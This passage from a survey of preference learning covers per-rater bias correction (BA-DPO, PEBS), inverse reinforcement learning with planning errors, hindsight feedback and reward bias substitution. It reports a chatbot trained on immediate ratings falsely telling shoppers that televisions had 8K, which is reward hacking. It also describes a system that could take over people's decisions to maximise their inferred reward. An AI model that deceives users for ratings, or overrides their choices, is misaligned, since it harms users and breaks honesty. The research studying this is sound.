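Giving every MultiPref rater a separate coefficient removed only 17% of the added length. Shuffling the rater identities gave a similar result, 16%, so the reduction did not depend on information about the raters. Only one person's votes update each separate coefficient, and under simple gradient descent the average of 227 such coefficients moves 227 times more slowly than a shared one. BA-DPO works better with a shared average plus a deviation for each rater, because every relevant vote updates the average.

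### Adjusting for how people use a scale

Numerical ratings contain more information about severity and use of the scale than votes do. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, estimates both for each rater and leaves the reward model itself unchanged:

rating = slope of the rater × reward model's score + offset of the rater + random error

A high offset describes a generous rater, and a steep slope describes someone who spreads ratings widely. With only a few ratings per person, fitting this line separately for everyone would mistake chance for personality. PEBS therefore uses empirical Bayes shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards the average rater:

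adjusted value = w × rater's own estimate + (1 − w) × average

w = variation between raters / (variation between raters + uncertainty of this rater's estimate)

The variation and the uncertainty are both measured as variances. Suppose, as an invented example, that the average offset is 60, the variance between raters is 100, and the offset estimated from a new rater's own ratings is 80. If that estimate is based on a few ratings and has a variance of 300, w is 0.25 and the adjusted offset is 65. If more ratings reduce the estimate's variance to 25, w rises to 0.8 and the adjusted offset rises to 76.

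Raj tested this on 1,394 participants in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. The table shows the typical error in predicting held-out ratings.

| Adjustment | Error (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| Same line for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate line for each rater | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 |

PEBS reduced the error by 8.58% compared with using a single line for everyone. Accuracy in predicting which of two answers a person would prefer stayed at exactly 68.34%, because a line with a positive slope never changes the order of two scores. If the reward model gives two answers scores of 1 and 2, a rater with slope 5 and offset 40 would give them 45 and 50, and one with slope 15 and offset 20 would give them 35 and 50, so both prefer the second answer. Only one of the 1,394 adjusted slopes was negative, and only slightly.

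Most of the improvement came from the offsets. Adjusting them alone reduced the error by 7.46%, compared with 0.74% for adjusting the slopes alone. The offsets still reduced the error when Raj shuffled the reward model's scores so that they contained no information about the answers. Knowing that someone is a generous rater helps predict their next rating, but not which answer they prefer.

Better-calibrated scores can still affect training when the size of a difference matters, or when a developer combines ratings from different people. On preference pairs, PEBS improved the average Bradley–Terry loss by 5.7%, though most of the gain came from a minority of people and the median pair hardly changed. Raj also used the adjusted scores to relabel pairs and train new policies with DPO. With Mistral-7B, accuracy on pairs from people not included in the training data rose by 12.9 percentage points.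 The rule about unchanged accuracy does not apply there because relabeling changed the training data.

PEBS beat the common line when it had at least five ratings per person, but did worse with about three. On MultiPref it improved predictions by only 0.47%, although Raj's formula had forecast 17.96%. The formula assumes continuous ratings with bell-shaped variation, whereas MultiPref uses ordered preference categories. In the main PRISM test, shrinkage made predictions worse for 28.1% of people. Estimates for people with few ratings move furthest towards the average, so Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when unusual views matter. Demographic details such as age, gender and region were a poor substitute for individual estimates. Only gender had a clear association with the offset, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

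### When a rater's bias changes

BA-DPO and PEBS give each rater fixed coefficients, but someone may judge differently at the end of a tiring shift. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that a rater's severity and consistency may change during an assessment, and that earlier answers can affect the rating of the next one.

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) consider the possibility that raters under lasting strain, for instance from reading many distressing conversations, may come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. If many raters shift in the same direction, the bias will not average out.

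Their model is simple. Let f be the share of votes that come from raters in an altered state and δ the amount by which that state changes the probability of choosing the comforting answer:

share of votes for the comforting answer = share without the effect + f × δ

If 20% of votes come from strained raters, and strain makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer's overall share of votes rises from 50% to 53%. The reward model would learn an advantage of about 0.12 for the comforting answer. With a weak training penalty of 0.1, a policy that initially wrote both answers equally often would then write the comforting one 77% of the time.

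Shared working conditions also reduce the information in the data. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and their judgements within a group correlate at 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation doesn't change the 3-point shift, but makes it harder to estimate.

These numbers are all illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no direct evidence that strain changes preference votes. The evidence of psychological harm comes mostly from content moderators and people who label unsafe material, who may work for the same contractors as preference raters under similar conditions. A company that records who cast each vote and when could check whether preferences drift during a session or after exposure to distressing prompts. The idea that strain changes votes would lose support if preferences stayed stable after the company accounted for changes in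 topics, models and instructions.

A modeller could extend BA-DPO by treating one person as two raters, one early in a shift and one late. If both judged some of the same kinds of pair, the modeller could estimate from their votes how much the person's bias had changed, but not which of the two was closer to neutral. Fatigue might change how people weigh the declared attribute and might also make them less reliable, so the model would need a term for each effect.

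### Estimates about people are personal data

A company that estimates how strongly each employee favours white names or validating answers holds sensitive information about its employees. Ferrara and colleagues recommend treating rater identities and individual bias estimates as personal data. They also suggest that the estimates could flag biased raters during a project, who might then get extra training or lose work.

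An individual coefficient is weak evidence for such a decision. The votes show only that one rater favours an attribute more than another rater does, so the person who stands out may be the only unbiased one in the group. The estimates were accurate for simulated raters who each cast about 400 votes and whose bias followed the model exactly, but MultiPref has about 136 votes per person. Looking for the effects of strain would require even more intrusive records, such as each person's working hours and the distressing material they had read.

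A developer who wants to correct a policy can often avoid identifying raters by using one shared coefficient, which did almost as well as individual ones. A company that wants individual estimates for another purpose, such as checking the quality of its instructions, can give raters pseudonyms and delete the estimates afterward.

### Differences worth keeping

Some differences between raters reflect experience or values. Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams*, asked eight mental health clinicians to score possible answers to questions about triage and documentation. Several answers could be reasonable, for example when deciding whether to admit a patient against their will. The team used a Bradley–Terry model with an offset and a slope for each clinician:

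log-odds that a clinician prefers A to B = offset + slope × (score of A − score of B)

The slope describes how sharply the clinician separates the options. Lamparth and colleagues assumed that most differences between strict and lenient clinicians were legitimate, so they limited how much the model could adjust for those differences. They also kept questions on which the experts disagreed. An expert separately ruled out plainly wrong answers, such as an incorrect billing code, because disagreement about those would not reflect different values.

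Ordinary users may differ even more. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked 20 chatbots separately for each of 115 frequent Arena users. The average correlation between a personal ranking and the overall one was 0.43 with Elo, a rating method from chess, and only 0.04 with the Bradley–Terry model. It concludes that overall rankings fail most users. But the large difference between the two methods suggests that noise explains part of the result. Some of these users had cast only 25 votes, which is very few for ranking up to 20 chatbots. The users also asked about different topics, so two people with the same values could still prefer different chatbots.

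When differences between raters reflect their values, a developer may want to keep several reward functions instead of one. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) trains a separate reward model for each user and keeps them all. *Modeling Multi-Rates Behavior with Bayesian Nonparametric MIRT* groups people with similar perspectives and places texts on a separate scale of racism for each group. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) instead trains automated judges to predict what share of people would prefer an answer, which preserves the disagreement in a single number.

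BA-DPO allows raters to differ much less. They can vary in how much they like a declared attribute, but they share one reward for everything else, and the final policy ignores their individual differences. This works better for names than for length. If one person wants brief answers and another wants detail, removing their average preference produces a compromise that may please neither, and separate rewards would serve them better.

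However, separate rewards do not remove a bias that all raters share. Suppose a developer trained one policy for each of the two raters who preferred "Emily", with β = 0.1 and a reference policy that used both names equally often. Each policy would use "Emily" more than 99% of the time.

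## Modelling short-sightedness and other planning errors

When feedback takes the form of actions, the effect of a planning error depends on the situation, so a modeller can't subtract it as they could a rater's bias towards longer responses. The same person may choose a salad when lunch is hours away and a doughnut when the shop is in front of them. To correct for this, a modeller has to describe the planner, the process that turns the person's preferences into actions, and then use it to infer those preferences from what the person does.

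### How plans go wrong

A myopic person ignores everything beyond a short horizon. Someone with a false belief may plan sensibly but from wrong information, for example by walking to a restaurant that has closed. Someone who discounts hyperbolically gives less weight to a delayed reward according to this formula:

present value = reward / (1 + k × delay)

The number k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and a person can have a reward of 10 or a reward of 15 two steps later.

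| When the person considers the choice | Present value of 10 | Present value of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 steps before the smaller reward | 2.0 | 2.14 |
| 3 steps before | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| When the smaller reward is available | 10 | 5 |

A short-sighted person may plan to wait for a reward of 15 but take an earlier reward of 10 when the time comes. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning rules out such reversals by assuming exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same number, such as 0.9. Delaying two rewards equally then shrinks their values by the same factor, so the person's preference between them never changes. Skalse and Abate (2025) note in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that no other form of discounting has this property.

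Interpreting the reversal with a model that assumes rational choice would lead to errors. Suppose the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in present value. When the smaller reward is available, the log-odds of taking it are 10 − 5 = 5, so the person takes it 99% of the time. Fitting a model without discounting to this choice would value the smaller reward at 5 more than the larger one, when it is worth 5 less. A model with exponential discounting could account for the choice as extreme impatience, but it would then wrongly predict that the person also plans to take the smaller reward.

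People with the same impatience may also behave differently if only some of them expect to change their minds. In an example from Skalse and Abate, buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so they go home. Someone who expects this has no reason to buy the membership.

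- A naive person expects to follow the plan, buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated person foresees going home and doesn't buy the membership.
- A resolute person buys the membership and exercises, because they stick to the original plan.

A modeller who assumed consistent planning might wrongly conclude that the naive person likes owning a membership and that the sophisticated person doesn't care about fitness.

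### Inferring preferences and errors together

Evans and colleagues put these errors into a model of someone walking through a small grid of streets to find lunch. Each restaurant has an immediate utility and a delayed one, so a doughnut can be tempting now and disappointing later. The model infers preferences and errors from the route:

1. List many possible people. Each has a value for every restaurant, beliefs about which are open, a level of random error and a value of k, and is either consistent, naive or sophisticated.
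2. Before looking at the route, treat all values within a chosen range as equally plausible.
3. Calculate how likely each possible person would be to take the observed route.
4. Give more weight to those who would have been likely to take it.

In one case, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian cafe but turns off at a doughnut shop on the way. If she had simply wanted a doughnut, she could have gone to an identical shop closer to where she started. Under the model, she is either very erratic or naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnut, because she set out for the cafe, but not by enough to resist the doughnut on the way.

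Beth reaches the cafe by a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop. A sophisticated person with Alice's preferences would do this to avoid temptation. But Beth's route also passes the noodle shop, which is closed. If she didn't know that, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the cafe.

A third case shows that the most frequent choice may not be the preferred one. The same person eats doughnuts on two of three walks and goes to the cafe on the other. A model that does not allow for time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts and has to treat the cafe visit as random error. The model of Evans and colleagues gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. This probability depends partly on the prior, and it rises if the prior gives less weight to high levels of random error.

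The team compared these inferences with people's judgements. In one experiment, 120 participants first saw evidence that the walker liked the cafe, and then rated explanations for routes like Alice's and Beth's. They rated giving in to temptation highest for routes like Alice's and avoiding temptation highest for routes like Beth's. Other participants, who wrote their own explanations without seeing that evidence, more often mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences, and the model ranked the explanations similarly. For the three walks, 54% of 50 participants thought the person preferred the cafe.

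With so few people, 54% is hard to distinguish from an even split. The first two experiments are better evidence that people explain actions by temptation and false belief as well as by preference. But agreement with human judges doesn't prove that the inferred preferences are right, because the judges also saw only the routes. Evans and colleagues call for alternatives to this standard.

### Why any goal fits any behaviour

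Evans and colleagues could separate preferences from errors because they had listed the possible errors in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what a modeller could learn without such a list. They suppose that the modeller knows a person's policy, meaning exactly what the person would do in every situation, and looks for a planner and a reward that together produce it.

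Every possible reward fits, given a suitable planner. The proof only needs a planner that ignores the reward and always outputs the observed policy. Several other absurd pairs fit too:

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Follows the observed policy whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Always maximises immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
| Always minimises immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else |
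| A reasonable planner, applied to the reward with its sign reversed | The opposite of a reasonable reward |

The last row means that if Alice's behaviour fits someone who values health and sometimes gives in to temptation, it also fits someone who hates health and plans as if she loved it. Both descriptions predict every step she takes, but a system trying to give her what she wants would do opposite things depending on which one it accepted. Similarly, any bias coefficient fits the votes, but here we can't even tell from the behaviour whether Alice wants an outcome or wants to avoid it.

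Scientists often choose the simplest explanation that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description:

1. Any pair that fits also generates the policy, with one short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
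2. A programmer can build the first three pairs in the table from the policy with a few extra instructions, so these pairs are close to the minimum.
3. A reasonable pair contains further information about which actions are mistakes and how serious they are, so it is probably longer.
4. Reversing the signs of a reasonable pair adds almost nothing to its length, so simplicity cannot rule out the opposite reward.

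Armstrong and Mindermann prove every step except the third for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture, and to support it they describe an experiment in which irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how large this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, between and within cultures, so a reasonable pair reflects the views of whoever chose it.

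The conjecture may be wrong, because human behaviour is complicated too. If the brain really works by pursuing goals with an imperfect planner, the shortest program for the behaviour might contain those goals and that planner, which would make the reasonable pair as short as any other. Even then, the absurd pairs would be only a few instructions longer and the reversed pair about the same length, so a modeller couldn't rely on simplicity to reject them.

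The argument doesn't undermine physics, although someone could similarly describe the universe as an empty starting state plus a law that dictates every later event. Physicists don't worry about this because they mainly want to predict what would happen under various conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the modeller can already predict everything the person would do. The modeller must still decide what to do on the person's behalf, and that decision depends on how the modeller divides the policy into planner and reward.

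Other definitions of simplicity don't remove the problem. Penalising slow programs doesn't rule out the planner that ignores the reward, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex rules out the first three pairs, but other absurd pairs can meet this requirement.

Observing a person's brain processes might help separate their preferences from their planning errors. In a poker example, Alice has a strong hand, but her opponent Bob is betting very confidently. She stays in the hand, which may mean that she wants to win money or that she wants to lose to Bob to flatter him. If she estimated her chances from the cards, she expected to win and probably wants money. If she estimated them from Bob's confidence, she expected to lose and probably wants Bob to win. But an observer would first have to know which brain processes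 represent cards, confidence and winning.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a modeller needs normative assumptions about the reward or the planner, which observation alone cannot supply. People often agree about one another's goals and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions. One candidate is that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, which would rule out the reversed pair.

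### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested how well a model can learn people's biases from their behaviour using only a few general assumptions. They were worried that a researcher who picks a bias from a list might pick the wrong one. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a model that explains the behaviour by hyperbolic discounting might infer that they enjoy long nights of writing.

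The team assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. By itself, this does not rule out the reversed reward, because someone could pursue the opposite of what they want in every task. The researchers therefore added one of two further assumptions, each with its own method:

- **Some rewards are known.** A neural network learns to imitate the person's planning on 7,000 tasks with known rewards. The researchers then keep the network fixed and search for the rewards that best explain the person's behaviour on 1,000 other tasks.
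- **The person is nearly rational.** The network first learns to imitate a simulated rational planner. The researchers then adjust the network and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour on 8,000 tasks.

They tested both on simulated people moving around a grid. The table shows how much of the maximum possible reward a system would obtain by planning with the inferred rewards. For the first two columns of figures, they trained the same kind of network to imitate a standard planner instead of the person.

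| Simulated person | Network assumes rational | Network assumes rational with random error | Learned, some rewards known | Learned, nearly rational | Exact rational planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 88.5% | 98.1% |
| Naive | 86.4% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 87.5% | 96.1% |
| Naive, with random error | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Overconfident, with random error | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% | 8.7% |
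| Average of all 12 types | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% | 71.9% |

On average, both learned planners did better than either fixed assumption. But when people made no random errors, an exact planner, which calculates the best route without a neural network, did better still, even for the naive person (last column). Shah and colleagues conclude that the network's inaccuracy hurt performance more than learning the bias helped, but this is true only for people who make no random errors. With random errors, the exact rational planner sometimes recovered less than a tenth of the possible reward, so a precise planner with a wrong assumption did much worse than an imprecise learned one.

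Without the initial training on rational behaviour, the second method obtained only 2.6% of the possible reward, but it predicted behaviour better. In grids with new walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the rational person's moves, compared with 64% for the version with the initial training. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that a model can predict behaviour well and still infer the wrong reward.

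All of these people were simulated, and each planned the same way in every task. A real person may be patient with money but impatient with food. A model of how they plan, learned from their shopping, might then be wrong about their eating, and knowing their rewards in a few easy tasks would not reveal the error.

### What a short-sighted person can reveal

If a modeller does know the planner, errors can make preferences easier to infer. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a driver who needs to merge into another lane. A rational driver merges the same way whether or not they care much about speed, so an observer learns nothing about this preference. A myopic driver who cares a lot about speed tries to overtake the car in front by leaving the road, while one who cares less merges normally.

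In a simulation of this, the driver's preferences had four possible settings, so an observer who guessed would give the true one a probability of 25%. After watching a driver who planned three steps ahead, an observer with the correct model typically gave it 50%. This fell to 44% for a driver who planned five steps ahead and to 25%, no better than guessing, for one who planned seven.

Random errors can help for a similar reason. If a perfectly rational person always chooses coffee over tea, an observer learns only that the person prefers coffee. If someone chooses coffee 62% of the time, the observer can also estimate how strong the preference is, using a model such as Bradley–Terry. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases behaviour with random error identifies the reward completely, even though rational behaviour reveals nothing about it.

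They also simulated overoptimism, loss aversion and other departures from rational planning in small random environments. Every departure except the one based on loss aversion could be more informative than rational behaviour at some strength. But many strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference harder.

The benefits also disappear if the model is wrong. When the team modelled systematically irrational people as rational with random error, the results could be worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. For example, a myopic person may walk to a small reward because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. Under the wrong model, this counts as evidence that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one, or better.

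An approximate model was often enough to avoid such mistakes. Modelling the right type of error at the wrong strength usually worked better than assuming random error, as did mistaking one form of myopia for another (a short horizon or steep discounting). Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task. This may be reasonable in a driving simulator, where the trainer controls the horizon and short-sighted driving can't injure anyone.

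### Preferences that a known discount rate leaves open

Even a correct model of discounting does not always reveal the reward. Suppose a modeller knows that two people are naive and have k = 1, as in the gym example. They could have the following rewards:

| | Wants to be fit | Likes being a member |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Reward for exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Reward from later benefits | 30 | 0 |
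| Value of buying, as seen at the start | 1 | 1 |
| Value of exercising, once at the gym | −1 | −1 |
| Best course without discounting | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

Both people buy a membership and go home. Even if they sometimes acted at random, one would make each choice as often as the other, because their present values match. Yet a system designed to help them should encourage the first person to exercise and leave the second alone.

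Skalse and Abate prove that this problem occurs in nearly every environment with a limited number of steps if the person weighs the next step differently from the system that will use the inferred reward. Whatever the person's reward, another reward then produces the same behaviour but makes a different course of action best. Observing the same situation for longer does not help, but observing a different one might, such as one that offers both people the health benefits without the exercise.

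A modeller who is also unsure of the discount rate faces a larger problem. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) showed formally that nearly all the usual models of behaviour are sensitive to errors in the discount rate or in the description of the environment, but suggested that small errors would presumably do little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) proved that, for a wide class of models, even a tiny error in the discount rate can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

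Suppose a modeller assumes a discount factor of 0.9 when the true one is 0.95. Consider a reward that adds 100 points for entering a room and takes away 111.1 points for leaving it one step later. Under the assumed factor, these cancel, because 0.9 × 111.1 = 100, so the modeller can't use the observed behaviour to rule this reward out. Under the true factor, they add up to a loss of 5.6 points. If the bonus were 10,000 points and the penalty grew in proportion, the loss would be 556 points, and the data don't limit the size of the bonus.

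An algorithm that favours small rewards would avoid such extreme cases, but its results would then depend partly on the prior. Some wrong parameters are less harmful. For example, getting the level of random error wrong only rescales the rewards, so the model still ranks the same options highest.

Hong and Bhatia (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They agree that a small, specially constructed bias in behaviour can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, this error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the person. Their experiments with simulated and human data support this, as do the results of Chan and colleagues for approximate models. Improving a model of planning is therefore worthwhile even if it will never be perfect, but modellers should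 also check how much the inferred reward changes when k changes a little.

Modellers can also be wrong about which options a person could consider. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) gives the example of a shopper who cannot judge a cheaper package on its merits and buys one with flashy packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that the shopper values flashy packaging. In the worst case, the robot infers the opposite of the true reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any realistic model of human behaviour could avoid all such mistakes.

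### Why the distant plan should count

Evans and colleagues treat undiscounted values as the person's preferences, so Alice's plan to eat at the cafe counts for more than the doughnut she eats. This is also a normative assumption. Skalse and Abate point out that when preferences change over time, there is no unambiguous sense in which one policy is better than another.

The distant plan depends less on timing, which is one reason to trust it. In the first example, the larger reward is 1.5 times the smaller one. At 100 steps before the smaller reward, the larger reward's present value is still 1.47 times that of the smaller one, but at the moment of choice it is only half. If a two-step delay should not matter much, the distant view is closer to correct.

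Some people also act to stop their later selves from abandoning a plan. If Beth takes a longer route to avoid the doughnut shop, her detour is better evidence that the plan reflects her preference than a stated intention, which takes no effort. A smoker's regret is also evidence of a preference not to smoke, although regret can depend on when someone asks about it.

On the other hand, the later choice may use better information. Someone who buys a gym membership may discover that exercise hurts more than expected, and skipping the gym then corrects a mistake in the plan. The later self also bears the effort that the earlier self only imagined. And a person who always followed plans made far in advance might keep postponing pleasures they would be right to enjoy. Bernheim and Rangel's rule, described earlier, would leave the rewards of 10 and 15 unranked, because the person chooses 10 at some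 times and 15 at others.

A modeller could give the plan priority only where separate evidence supports it, such as people going out of their way to avoid temptation. This matters because a system that models people as irrational has a reason to overrule them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system maximising the inferred reward of someone who plans badly can obtain more of that reward by taking over the person's decisions. Their formalism has no term for self-determination. A system could instead remind Alice of her plan or offer to order lunch in advance, and leave the decision to her.

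### Feedback given in hindsight

Short-sightedness also affects ratings of advice, because people usually rate it before they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that these ratings depend on the rater's prediction of the outcome, which the AI can influence. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards an AI for making people too optimistic.

They propose collecting the rating after the outcome. Waiting for real outcomes would be slow and sometimes harmful, so their method simulates them:

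1. The AI gives advice to a real or simulated user.
2. The user makes a decision, such as buying a television.
3. A separate simulation works out what happens next, for example that the television lacks a feature the user needed.
4. The rater sees this outcome and then judges the advice.

The simulation must not depend on what the AI told the user. Mistakes in the simulation then give the AI no incentive to mislead people, though these mistakes may still teach it to give bad advice.

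The main test used a simulated shop in which the chatbot could see the products' features but the customer couldn't. During training, a language model played both the customer and the rater. During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose while the customer's true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. After training with hindsight, it said that none of the televisions did.

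The team then had 200 people each shop with one of the two chatbots and rate the service from 1 to 5, before and after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then return the product, and the team used these returns to calculate the regret rate. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for no purchase and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

| Feedback used in training | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | True utility | Regret rate |
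|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so a developer who collected only those would have missed a large difference in the quality of the advice. The evidence of a rating bias is unusually clear because the researchers set each shopper's requirement and could check whether the product met it, which isn't possible with advice about a career or a relationship.

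Other recent evidence suggests that raters need to see outcomes. In an experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants were not told the correct answers, and their ratings of an assistant depended little on how often it had been right. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) describes an easier approach, which asks raters to imagine someone following the advice for several months. This may encourage more careful thought, but raters have to predict the outcome themselves, so persuasive advice can still mislead them.

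Hindsight corrects false beliefs better than it corrects impatience. The shoppers wanted the same product throughout but were wrong about what they were buying. In the gym example, the person knows the costs and benefits but weighs them differently at different times. A rater who judged the advice to exercise right after working out would have experienced the cost of 16 but not yet the benefit of 30. A rating collected one step later would include both. Whoever chooses when to collect the rating therefore influences how much the later benefits count.

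## Checking whether the correction worked

Developers usually test a corrected reward on a fixed set of answers. They may check that its scores no longer rise with length and that it still picks the better answer in labelled pairs. A reward can pass every such test and still make the trained policy worse, because the policy learns to write whatever the new reward scores highly, and those answers may differ from the ones used to measure the bias. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues prove that tests on a fixed set cannot rule this out and describe what a developer would have to measure instead.

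### Success, substitution and overcorrection

Their check compares two policies that start from the same reference policy and train with the same penalty for leaving it. One trains on the original reward and the other on the corrected reward. The outcome depends on how two quantities differ between them:

- **Target reward.** This is the average target reward of the answers each policy writes.
- **Drift in other features.** This is the change in the average of any other feature the developer regards as a bias. If the correction targets length, an example is a confident tone.

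| Target reward | Other features stay the same | Another feature drifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In a typical case of bias substitution, a policy that can no longer earn reward by writing long responses earns it by sounding certain instead. But the definition covers drift in either direction, so a length correction that raised quality and also reduced sycophancy would count as a contaminated success, even though few developers would object to it. The direction of the drift is therefore worth reporting along with the label.

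### Why tests on a fixed set are not enough

Suppose a reward model gives equal weight to an answer's length, confidence and real quality. The target reward is quality alone, and the correction removes length. The correction looks excellent on the fixed test set, where the three features vary equally and are uncorrelated. The score's correlation with length falls from 0.58 to 0, and its correlation with quality rises from 0.58 to 0.71.

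Four developers now train with this reward, each starting from a different reference policy. The policies differ only in how length correlates with confidence and quality in their answers. Each feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and β is 1. Training then raises a feature's mean by its own weight in the reward, plus the weight of each other feature times the correlation between the two. For example, if length has a 0.25 correlation with quality, the original reward raises average quality by 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, while the corrected reward raises it by only 1.

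| Reference policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Confidence, original → corrected reward | Quality, original → corrected reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Success |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.25 → 1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

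In all four cases, the correction lowers average length by exactly 1. A developer who measured only the length of the trained policies' responses would still see no difference between the cases.

The example adapts the construction in Lamparth and colleagues' proof. The test answers, the two rewards and the target reward are the same in all four cases, so any statistic a developer calculates from them is also the same, including accuracy, win rates, correlations and distances between rewards. This is true even if the developer knows the target reward of every test answer. Adding more test answers, or a new subset for sycophancy, does not help. The near-zero prediction gap of Bias-Adjusted DPO is similarly limited evidence, because it comes from held-out votes on existing answers.

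The proof requires the test answers to come from somewhere other than the reference policy, as they do in standard benchmarks. A developer who samples answers from the reference policy and knows β can weight each one by e^(reward/β) to estimate what the trained policy would write. This works badly when training is strong (low β). At β = 0.1, an answer that scores one point higher gets about 22,000 times the weight, so the estimate may depend on only a few answers.

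Fixed tests can still be useful predictors despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results when the reward model picked the best of several answers, and 0.61 with results after PPO training. A developer can reasonably use such tests to discard bad corrections early, but not to conclude that a correction succeeded.

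Tests that compare only rankings also miss changes in the spread of scores. Halving every score preserves the rankings but affects training in the same way as doubling β. Subtracting a bias usually changes the spread, so the corrected policy may differ partly because the scores moved it less far from the reference policy. In the example, the standard deviation of the scores falls from 1.73 to 1.41. If the developers rescaled the corrected scores to the original spread, confidence and quality would both end at 1.22 instead of 1. For reference policy A, confidence would then rise from 1 to 1.22, and the success would count as contaminated.

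### What would be enough

Lamparth and colleagues also prove a converse. If a developer measures the target reward and the other features on the answers of both trained policies, those two quantities always give the correct outcome. The result needs several assumptions:

- The developer can measure the target reward.
- The developer has listed the features that count as biases.
- No listed feature duplicates another, and each can vary while the others stay fixed.
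- The rewards and features stay within finite bounds.

The third assumption holds only roughly for text, since a three-word answer has little room for exclamation marks. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by the two quantities, but the result helps developers decide which evidence to collect. It also applies to variants of DPO, such as R-DPO, because it requires only a policy from before the correction and one from after.

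Measured drift is almost never exactly zero, so the team counts a change only if it exceeds the margin of error. A small study has wide margins, so it can easily find no drift. Developers would do better to decide beforehand how much drift would matter and then collect enough answers to detect it. Tracking many features, on the other hand, makes false alarms more likely. With ten unrelated features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The team accepts these false alarms so that it misses fewer real substitutions.

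### A length penalty that made a model overconfident

To see whether substitution occurs in ordinary training, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, with a public reward model from the Skywork series. They used GRPO, an algorithm that compares several answers to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens from each score and repeated the training four times at each setting. They then tested the trained models on new questions, including multiple-choice questions from MMLU and trivia questions from TriviaQA. On the TriviaQA questions, the models also had to state their confidence.

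| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Confidence separates right from wrong (0.5 = chance) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
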